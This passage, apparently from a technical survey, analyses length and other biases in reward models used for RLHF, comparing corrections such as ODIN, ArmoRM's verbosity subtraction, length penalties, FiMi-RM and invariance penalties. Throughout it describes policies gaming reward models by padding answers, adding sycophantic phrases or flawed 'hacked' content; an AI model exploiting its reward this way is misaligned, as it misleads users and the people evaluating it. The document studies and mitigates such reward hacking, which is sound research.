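| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In HelpSteer, the other four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness. Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, but adds almost nothing because the correctness ratings already contain the information it provides about helpfulness.

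In HelpSteer2, the correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness is high enough to suggest that annotators carry the same mistakes into both ratings. Someone who overlooks a false claim, for example, will rate both too high. Agreement between annotators is 0.79, so averaging three of them gives each rating a reliability of about 0.92. With independent errors, the two ratings could hardly correlate above that value, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing.

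Wang and colleagues conclude from the low correlations in HelpSteer2 that verbosity influenced their annotators less than in the earlier dataset. But these correlations pool all prompts. If difficult prompts draw long answers and low ratings, the pooled figure can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. A longer answer can also deserve a higher correctness rating by including more of the relevant facts, since HelpSteer's definition of correctness requires all of them as well as no errors.

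Experiments give more direct evidence of a halo effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed annotators some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers also told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and annotators missed more errors in the assertive answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, but the annotators reported more. Tone was probably the main reason, but the result shows that shorter answers can be more accurate and still score lower for correctness.

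Developers often use language models as annotators instead, and the models' scores for different attributes can be even more strongly correlated. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 rated several attributes in one reply, its earlier scores influenced the later ones. The correlation between scores was 0.979 for GPT-4 and 0.315 for humans. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 GPT-4o judgments statistically and found that the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on one underlying factor. The published results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the correctness and style scores.

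A high correlation between trait scores doesn't prove a halo effect, because good writers often do well on several criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined essay scores from 12 language models. The raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but they averaged only 0.26 after a statistical model accounted for real differences between essays. That figure depends heavily on the method. Values for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

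### Heads that share features

Even if the ratings were perfectly independent, the heads' scores might not be. Head k's score is usually a weighted sum, w_k · f, of the numbers f that the shared network uses to represent a response. If padding an answer changes f by Δ, the score changes by w_k · Δ, which is zero only if the weighted changes cancel out. Training is unlikely to produce weights that do this unless the data include answers that differ in length but not in the attribute.

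In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze a network already trained as an ordinary preference model and fitted 19 attribute heads on top. Any length feature that the preference training had created was therefore available to every head. Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with the verbosity score, and the researchers corrected for this before combining the scores. The ratings used to fit the heads may have caused some of this correlation, so the result can't show how much came from the shared network.

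Zhang and colleagues see sharing as an advantage. They train a preference head and several attribute heads together, and prove that the average attribute score is at least c times the preference score, minus a constant ε. A high preference score should therefore imply decent attribute scores. But the theorem establishes little about how strong this link is. It assumes the features are bounded, so the inequality holds for any heads if ε is large enough. And if the link is strong, padding that raises the preference score could raise the attribute scores too.

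### What the combined reward pays for length

Small effects of length on individual scores add up when developers combine the scores. In the invented example below, four quality heads each have a weight of 0.2, and a verbosity head has a weight of zero. The third column shows how much each score rises when an answer gets 100 words longer without improving.

| Head | Weight | Rise per 100 words of padding | Contribution to the combined reward |
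|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Complexity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0 | any | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **0.26** |

The combined reward rises by 0.26 for every 100 words of padding, although no head was meant to reward length. If the slopes stay constant, 300 words of padding add 0.78. The policy would have to raise its correctness score by 3.9 points on a 0–4 scale to gain as much from correctness alone.

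Among answers that differ only in padding, the covariance of length with the combined reward is 0.26 times the variance of length. Because this covariance is positive, Lu and Jiang's covariance law implies that training makes the answers longer. The growth stops only when the slopes flatten, the KL penalty outweighs the gain, or answers reach a maximum length.

Even when verbosity has no weight, length still raises the combined reward because the other heads' scores rise with it. Spreading the same weight over more heads doesn't help. Random errors tend to cancel when developers average many scores, but biases in the same direction don't. With a total weight of 0.8 and an average slope of 0.325, the combined reward rises with length at a slope of 0.26, whether there are four heads or forty. Moving all the weight to coherence, the head whose score rises least with length, would still leave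 a slope of 0.16.

### A correctness score that overlooks errors

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. One was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large NVIDIA model with separate heads for the HelpSteer2 attributes, which makes it possible to test whether a correctness head measures correctness. Each answer came in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the general-knowledge set, the short versions averaged 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 400.

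The researchers plotted the Nemotron model's correctness score against its verbosity score for the short and detailed versions. If the heads worked as their names suggest, right and wrong answers would fall on opposite sides of the plot, whatever their length. Only the safety answers separated clearly. In mathematics and code, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The model's accuracy shows the same pattern, at 87.5% for safety, 71.2% for general knowledge, 59.8% for mathematics and 59.4% for code, compared with 50% for guessing.

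The overlap shows that the correctness head misses many errors. That alone doesn't show that length raises the correctness score, and Liu and colleagues report no correlation between the two scores. But a head that can't detect an error has to rank the answers by something else, and length is an obvious candidate.

Accuracy across styles gives some evidence of this. The Nemotron model chose the right answer 81.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, but only 56.1% of the time when the wrong answer did. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a single score, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 46.6%. The multi-attribute model was less sensitive to style, but it is more than 40 times larger, so its separate heads may not be the reason. The styles also differ in both length and formatting, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

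In one example from the benchmark, another reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a seven-word phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct sentence.

### Length that adds content and length that doesn't

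An answer can be longer because it explains more or because it repeats itself. Suppose that in the training data, every extra 100 words come with one more useful fact. A reward of 0.3 per fact and a reward of 0.3 per 100 words give the same score to every answer in that data, so more of it can't distinguish them. The scores differ only when a policy starts to pad its answers. Adding 300 empty words raises the length reward by 0.9 and leaves the fact reward unchanged.

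A correlation between length and reward may be spurious or may reflect real quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. Length often isn't spurious by this definition, because it stands in for useful detail that nobody has measured. They argue that the legitimate part of length's effect can't be determined from preference data alone.

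Researchers therefore have to change length and content separately. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge seems to have rewarded additional content more than additional words, but that content was not always useful to people. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long answer and human judges preferred a short one.

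*Judging the Judges* (2026) combines two tests, one that adds filler to a complete answer and one that cuts a complete answer short. Together they separate the explanations better than either does alone.

| What the judge responds to | Original or padded answer? | Complete or shortened answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Prefers the padded one | Prefers the complete one |
| Quality alone | Prefers the original or has no preference | Prefers the complete one |
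| Neither | No preference | Chooses at random |

Only the padding test can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality. Three of the five judges in the study favored padding, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, but also chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the shortening tests. A Claude model had a padding bias of −0.12 and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. A judge can therefore reward both completeness and filler, and the raw correlation between its scores and length would mix the two.

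Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models and language-model judges prefer padded answers. They had a language model write a wordier version of each answer, then rewrote that version back into a plain one, so that both carried traces of rewriting. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across length and four other features, such as flattery, the average correlation with preference was 0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for humans. The two versions can still differ in content. In the published example, the wordier answer about the benefits of exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions stress hormones.

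### How much of the gain from training was length?

Singhal and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, grouped the answers by length into 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group could not come from a shift to longer answers.

They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and peaked at a set target. As a simpler alternative, they sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with the original model's answers.

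| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned one. The 2% figure is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%.

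The judges in this experiment must have been responding to something besides length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the experiment as a case in which an apparent quality gain was mostly length and not content, but the results don't quite support that. The comparison within length groups has a similar limit, since it attributes to length any useful content that came with the extra words.

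Later measurements also found that gains were partly real and partly inflated. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO improved win rates even against reference answers of similar length, but the improvement looked larger against answers of a fixed length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* also cites a test in which correcting an automatic chat benchmark for length raised its agreement with a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

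The direction of length bias is no longer predictable. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, using wrong answers of about 184 words, correct answers of about 171 words, and wordier versions of the correct answers that averaged 477 words. An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy. All five models had a significant length bias. An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually preferred the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models were biased against length and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for wordiness and seem to have overcorrected.

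*RM-Bench* had already included one such model in 2024. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct was right 69.4% of the time when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but 57.5% when the right answer did. In a combined reward, opposite biases in different heads could partly cancel out. But developers who subtracted a length penalty because they assumed that every score rises with length would make a reward model of the newer kind worse.

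## Does a separate length head remove the bias?

Setting the verbosity head's weight to zero leaves the influence of length in the other scores, and a fixed length penalty can overcorrect. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the reward model to move that influence into a separate head, then discards the head before training the policy. This removes almost all of the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model still tends to favor the longer of two answers.

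### How ODIN separates length from quality

ODIN puts two linear heads on one network, a quality head with score Q and a length head with score L. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum:

−log σ(Q(chosen) + L(chosen) − Q(rejected) − L(rejected)).

If annotators picked an answer for its length, the length head can account for that choice, so the quality head doesn't have to. But the sum of two linear heads is equivalent to one linear head, and this loss doesn't depend on how the reward is divided between them. ODIN therefore adds two more losses.

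The correlation loss is

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length), where length is the number of tokens.

It reaches its minimum of −1 when Q's correlation with length is 0 and L's is 1. Training calculates these correlations across a batch of different prompts, separately for the chosen and rejected answers.

The orthogonality loss is |w_Q · w_L|, the absolute dot product of the two heads' weights. It is zero when the weight vectors are at right angles, so minimizing it encourages the network to represent length and quality as separate directions in its features. The scores can still be correlated when the weights are at right angles, because the features themselves can be correlated, so this loss can't replace the correlation loss.

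Shrinking all the quality head's weights to zero would remove its correlation with length and make the dot product zero, but it would also make the head useless. Weight normalization prevents this by controlling the size of a weight vector separately from its direction.

Chen and colleagues added both extra losses to the preference loss, each with a coefficient of 1. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives only Q as its reward.

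### The longer answer still usually wins

The team trained reward models from Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They measured the correlation between reward and length with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Reward model | Kendall's τ with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer |
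|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Correlation loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Both losses (ODIN) | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation loss accounted for nearly all of the reduction in length bias. It penalizes only linear correlation, yet the rank correlation disappeared too, and accuracy fell by less than one point. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always picking the longer answer would match the annotators' choice in 66% of the test pairs.

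But the last column shows that when annotators preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Since annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the table implies that ODIN scores the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. By this measure, ODIN removed less than half of the ordinary model's excess over the annotators' rate.

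Accuracy below 50% on these pairs doesn't prove that the remaining preference is spurious, though. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 82% of pairs, and annotators choose wrongly 25% of the time, regardless of length. They would then choose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, as they did here. A perfect judge of quality would agree with them on 93% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer, but on only 40% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one, because most of those choices would be mistakes. Padding the test answers without improving them would help distinguish the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

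### Why zero correlation can hide a preference for length

A correlation across many prompts mixes two things: whether longer answers to the same prompt score higher, and whether prompts with long answers have high scores overall. The two can cancel out, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.00 |
| A | 200 | 1.26 |
| B | 300 | 0.87 |
| B | 400 | 1.13 |

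For each prompt, the longer answer scores 0.26 higher. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is exactly zero, because the scores for prompt B are 0.13 lower overall.

A reward model can learn this kind of cancellation without increasing its Bradley–Terry loss, because that loss ignores a constant added to all the scores for one prompt. The model can lower its scores on prompts that get long answers. ODIN's correlation loss doesn't rule this out, since it never compares the two answers to one prompt. But policy training and best-of-n sampling depend on that comparison. A policy can't choose its prompts, and lowering all the scores on prompt B doesn't change which answer scores higher, so the policy still gets more reward for writing the longer one.

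This may explain ODIN's results, but the published figures don't include correlations within prompts. Another possible explanation is a curved relationship between length and score. If scores rise up to a medium length and then fall, the overall correlation can be zero even though padding a short answer still raises its score.

Lamparth and colleagues measured both kinds of correlation for a different correction, by Huang and colleagues. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve from the finished scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within prompts, the four strongest models ended up favoring shorter answers, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, all five models ended up favoring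 longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before.

The researchers then used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 responses. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two. Accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points for one model. Judged by the overall correlation alone, all of these corrections would have looked successful.

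### Comparing policies at the same length

Because language-model judges can favor longer responses too, Chen and colleagues compared policies of similar average length. They trained many policies with each method, plotted each policy's quality score against its average length, and drew a line, called the Pareto front, through the best scores at each length. A better method has a higher front.

GPT-4 supplied the quality scores by comparing each policy's answers with those of the original Vicuna model on 300 open-ended prompts. It saw each pair in both orders, since judges can also favor a position. The score was

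50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts,

so 50 means no better and no worse than the original. A policy with 40% wins and 30% losses would score 60.

The team ran this comparison with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no separate network to predict rewards. ODIN had the higher front with both algorithms at average lengths of 210 tokens or more (the original model averaged 220). The ordinary reward model had an advantage in the search, because its results included runs with length penalties and a limit on the size of the reward, and its tuning used more computing power.

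Eight college students compared answers from ODIN's policies with answers from policies that used the ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three average lengths, about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, with at least three ratings per comparison. They preferred ODIN at every length, and its lead grew as the answers got longer. Their instructions asked for brevity, but this can't have helped ODIN much because the average lengths matched. The human ratings are stronger evidence than the GPT-4 scores, because choosing policies by those scores could have favored some of GPT-4's biases.

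When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9 in one published example, the ODIN policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens. A PPO policy with a length penalty made the same correction in 69 tokens and added that it was glad to have helped.

Knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. TruthfulQA scores were 32.7% before training, about 34.6% after training with ODIN, and 33.7% to 33.9% after training with the ordinary reward model. Chen and colleagues state that ODIN's policies did better at every length, but at 260 tokens the policy trained with the ordinary reward model was slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks.

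Later teams have had less success with ODIN. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Bu and colleagues in which a GPT-4o judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 31%. The ODIN answers averaged 206 tokens and the others 261, so the judge may have rewarded length. In a 2026 test by Kim and colleagues, ODIN's length-adjusted win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy. The untrained model scored 17.0%, higher than ODIN, which suggests that the training run may have failed. In another comparison, ODIN lost gold reward on unfamiliar prompts.

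### Clipping the reward or charging for each token

Before turning to a new reward model, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent padding by adjusting the reinforcement learning. A stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter but also lowered their quality scores. Smaller updates in PPO raised the Pareto front of quality score against length by about 2.5 points. Training on more responses from slightly older versions of the policy made answers longer, although the team had expected it to reduce hacking.

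Reward clipping replaces any score above a threshold c with c, and any score below −c with −c, so a policy gains nothing by pushing a score past c. This helped at some thresholds, but a threshold of 1 kept ReMax from learning effectively, because clipping also discards real improvements above the threshold. Clipping also doesn't distinguish length from quality, so padding still raises scores below the threshold as much as before.

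A length penalty is more direct. It replaces the reward R with

R − α × number of tokens.

To remove the linear correlation exactly, α would have to equal the covariance of reward and length divided by the variance of length. Chen and colleagues point out that this value can keep changing during training as the policy's answers change. They tried several fixed values of α. The penalty improved the front for both algorithms, but less than ODIN did.

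A penalty can also damage other qualities. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Accuracy on open-ended trivia | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
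| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The strongest length penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but the model got fewer trivia questions right and became more confident in its answers. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their levels before training, so the penalty seems to have caused the change. The size of the change is uncertain, since the lowest trivia score has a 95% interval of 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages the model from expressing doubt, which takes extra words. The penalty is in effect a reward for brevity, and it can interfere with accuracy as any other attribute reward can.

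When retested in one setting, a length penalty built into DPO lowered the win rate of summaries from about 56% to 45%, although the GPT-4 judge may have favored the longer summaries.

### Subtracting verbosity from every head

ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 attribute heads on a frozen network, corrects each head before combining them. Once they had fitted the heads to ratings from eight datasets, Wang and colleagues took two more steps:

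1. They replaced each attribute score r_i with r_i − λ_i × v, where v is the score of the verbosity head. They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with v on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses.
2. They trained a small gating network to read the prompt and assign a weight to each corrected score. The weights can't be negative and always add up to 1.

The gating network can give more weight to safety on a dangerous request and to helpfulness on a mathematics problem. But its weights can't be negative, so it can't cancel a length bias that most of the heads share, and that bias has to be corrected before the network combines their scores.

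The earlier example, in which the combined reward rose by 0.26 for every 100 words of padding, shows what the subtraction does. Suppose the verbosity score rises by 0.5 for the same padding. The four quality heads rise by 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the required values of λ are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. Each corrected head then has a slope of zero. With a weight of 0.2 on each head, this amounts to subtracting 0.52 times the verbosity score from the combined reward, and

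0.26 − 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.

In this example, correcting every head also corrects the total, because covariances add up when the weights are fixed. Lamparth and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for ArmoRM's final score. Rank correlations don't add up this way, and ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt. If the gating network gives a head more weight on the prompts where that head's score still rises with verbosity, the bias returns in the total.

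ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary preference model whose network it reuses. Wang and colleagues don't report results without the verbosity correction, so the gain could come entirely from the heads and the gating. They also didn't train a policy on ArmoRM's scores.

The only direct evidence about length is thin. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether ArmoRM prefers shorter or longer answers and found an effect of −0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero but based on only three pairs. It also found that the direction representing verbosity inside the network was almost unrelated to the reward. That test used the average of the 19 heads and left out the gating network, so it can't show whether the final score is free of the bias.

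### When the policy's answers change

A length penalty and ArmoRM's subtraction both use coefficients that developers set in advance. The next table applies two such corrections to the same example. One subtracts 0.26 per 100 words, and the other subtracts 0.52 times the verbosity score. Both work perfectly on the reference data in the first row. The other rows show what could happen when the policy writes differently.

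| Type of padding | Rise in combined reward per 100 words | Rise in verbosity score | Left after length penalty | Left after verbosity subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the reference data | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Very long answers, where extra words earn little | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Very long answers, with verbosity near its maximum | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.21 |
| A new style that the quality heads overrate | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.14 | +0.14 |

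In the second row, both corrections are too strong and push the policy to shorten even useful answers. In the third, the length penalty still works, but the verbosity subtraction fails because the verbosity head has stopped responding to length. A policy could reach that region by writing very long answers. In the fourth, padding raises the reward again under both methods. The policy will tend to settle on styles for which the correction is too weak.

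ODIN has no fixed coefficient, but it has a similar problem because its heads learn to separate length from quality on the training comparisons and don't change while the policy trains. Retraining both heads on new comparisons of the policy's answers would update the separation, but the published experiments trained the reward model only once.

### Fitting a curve instead of a line

ODIN's loss and the length penalty both treat the effect of length as linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that it is not, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Their reward model's scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and sometimes fell slightly. A linear correction that suits short answers would therefore be too strong for long ones, as in the second row of the table above.

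The FiMi-RM method first trains an ordinary reward model. A small second network then learns to predict the reward from an answer's length alone, which gives a curve instead of a straight line. In the last stage, the reward model learns to fit the preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the second network's predictions. The two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the curve adjusts as the reward model changes.

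Zhao and colleagues compared this method with ODIN and a length penalty on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, where the chosen answer was longer in 58% of test pairs. They used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses and to label 8,000 pairs for DPO. They then had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with those of the model before this training, and statistically adjusted its verdicts to remove the estimated effect of length.

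| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer | Adjusted win rate, best of 8 | Adjusted win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
| | Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% |
| | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% |
| | FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 57.4% |
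| | Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 57.8% |
| | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 59.5% |

ODIN again narrowed the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pairs but did not close it. These accuracies imply that ODIN favored the longer answer in about 63% of pairs on both base models, compared with 65% and 69% for the ordinary reward models. FiMi-RM favored the longer answer in 57% and 54%, close to the annotators' 58%. Overall accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points among the four methods on each base model, so FiMi-RM lost about as many correct choices on one kind of pair as it gained on the other.

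The gains for policies were smaller. ODIN beat the ordinary reward model in all four comparisons, but by less than a point in three. With DPO on the Qwen model, answers averaged 244 tokens with ODIN, 254 with the ordinary reward model and 174 with FiMi-RM. Zhao and colleagues report no error margins, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. FiMi-RM also relies on correlations across a batch, so it isn't guaranteed to prevent a bias within prompts, though the measured gap shrank.

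In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues report another improvement over a length penalty, using a causal method that discourages the reward model from treating long and short answers differently. Their policies produced better answers at a given length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. With stronger settings, the reward models ranked shorter answers higher, which Wang and colleagues count as less bias. Past a certain point, though, this becomes a bias toward short answers, which Fein and colleagues found in several newer reward models.

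### Removing length that deserves credit

The main objection to all these corrections is that extra length is sometimes useful. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, noting that people often prefer detailed answers and that some prompts explicitly ask for them. If good answers are longer on average, a reward uncorrelated with length is not an accurate measure of quality.

The example makes the cost visible. Suppose that in the reference data, every 100 extra words bring 0.26 points of undeserved reward and useful detail that deserves 0.10. The combined reward then rises by 0.36 per 100 words, and a correction that removes the correlation has to subtract all of it. Three answers that are each 100 words longer than a basic one would change as follows:

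| Extra 100 words | Deserved change | Change before correction | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding only | 0 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| A typical amount of useful detail | +0.10 | +0.36 | 0 |
| Twice the typical amount | +0.20 | +0.46 | +0.10 |

The correction ranks these three answers in the right order because it subtracts the same amount from each. The best reply to the objection is that a corrected reward can still favor detail, provided the answer contains more of it than its length would predict. ODIN's results at matched lengths support this, since its policies wrote better answers at both 220 and 265 tokens. But a typical amount of useful detail no longer increases the reward, so training doesn't encourage the policy to add it to a basic answer. Comparing policies at the same length can't reveal this loss, because it doesn't test whether that length is suitable for either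 policy's answers.

A single correction also treats a request for a one-word answer the same as a request for an essay. Bu and colleagues' method, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two heads but adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt. According to Lamparth and colleagues, ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, as judged by GPT-4o, even though its answers were shorter (228 tokens compared with 261). That is better than ODIN's result in the same study, but it comes from a single run, and ALBM's answers were also longer than ODIN's. The restored length score can't distinguish useful detail from padding either, so on prompts where its weight is high, the policy can again earn reward by writing more.

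## Can a reward model be cleaned of biases other than length?

ODIN can give length a separate head because a program can count tokens exactly. Flattery and prejudice can't be counted this way, and developers can't build a head for a bias they haven't noticed. Other methods require different prior knowledge, and some require none about the bias. The evidence for these methods also varies in strength. Training a policy on the repaired reward is a stronger test than checking how well the reward model ranks existing answers, because the policy can exploit any remaining flaws.

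| Repair | What developers must supply | Test of the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalty | A label for the bias on every answer | Trained policies |
| Editing a finished reward model | Example pairs that show the bias | Ranking accuracy, and best-of-n in one case |
| Counterfactual training pairs | A list of what makes an answer good | Ranking accuracy and best-of-n |
| Information bottleneck | Nothing about the bias | Trained policies |
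| Factored representation | Nothing about the bias | Trained policies |

### Penalizing a bias that has a name

The causal method in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which reduced length bias, works for any bias that developers can label. Wang and colleagues sort the training answers into groups, for instance by whether they contain a flattering phrase, and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

λ Σ MMD(rewards in group m, rewards in group m′), summed over pairs of groups.

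The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, including their spread and shape as well as their averages. The penalty pushes the reward model to give every group the same distribution of scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for an unbiased reward. Matching scores overall can hide a preference within individual prompts, as can ODIN's zero correlation.

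The penalty can also apply to a reward model that is correct. Suppose a phrase appears in 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, and a perfect reward model gives 1 to every chosen answer and 0 to every rejected one. Answers with the phrase then average 0.8 and answers without it average 0.2, so the model is penalized for bias. A conditional version of the penalty avoids this by comparing answers with and without the phrase separately within the chosen group and within the rejected group. In the example, neither group shows a difference in reward.

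Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in these proportions and trained policies with PPO. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts on which all 50 contained the phrase. It was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. This is a large effect on what the policies wrote, but the measure is narrow, because it excludes a prompt even if 49 of its 50 responses contained the phrase. The user in these prompts also suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The test is therefore better evidence that the penalties reduce a verbal habit than that they make policies less willing to endorse mistakes.

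The conditional penalty did not always perform better than the unconditional one. In a test with film reviews, the team edited the data so that positive reviews were tied to one topic, then trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. For reviews that mentioned comedy, the conditional penalty cut the bias score from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%. The unconditional penalty cut the bias score only to 12.4 and raised accuracy to 89.5%.

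In a test of discrimination, the researchers sorted answers into 60 demographic groups. The average discrimination score of the trained policies fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. But on questions that only hinted at a person's gender, the conditional penalty raised the score from 0.181 to 0.264.

### Editing a finished reward model

Developers who discover a bias after training can try to remove it without retraining. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs that each match a sound answer with a "hacked" one. The pairs cover 13 patterns, such as invented authority, broken reasoning and the removal of necessary caveats. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, lawyers prepared the sound answers, a language model inserted one flaw into each, and law students reviewed the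 results. The flawed versions averaged 1.01 times the length of the sound ones, so length can explain little of a reward model's preference between the two. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

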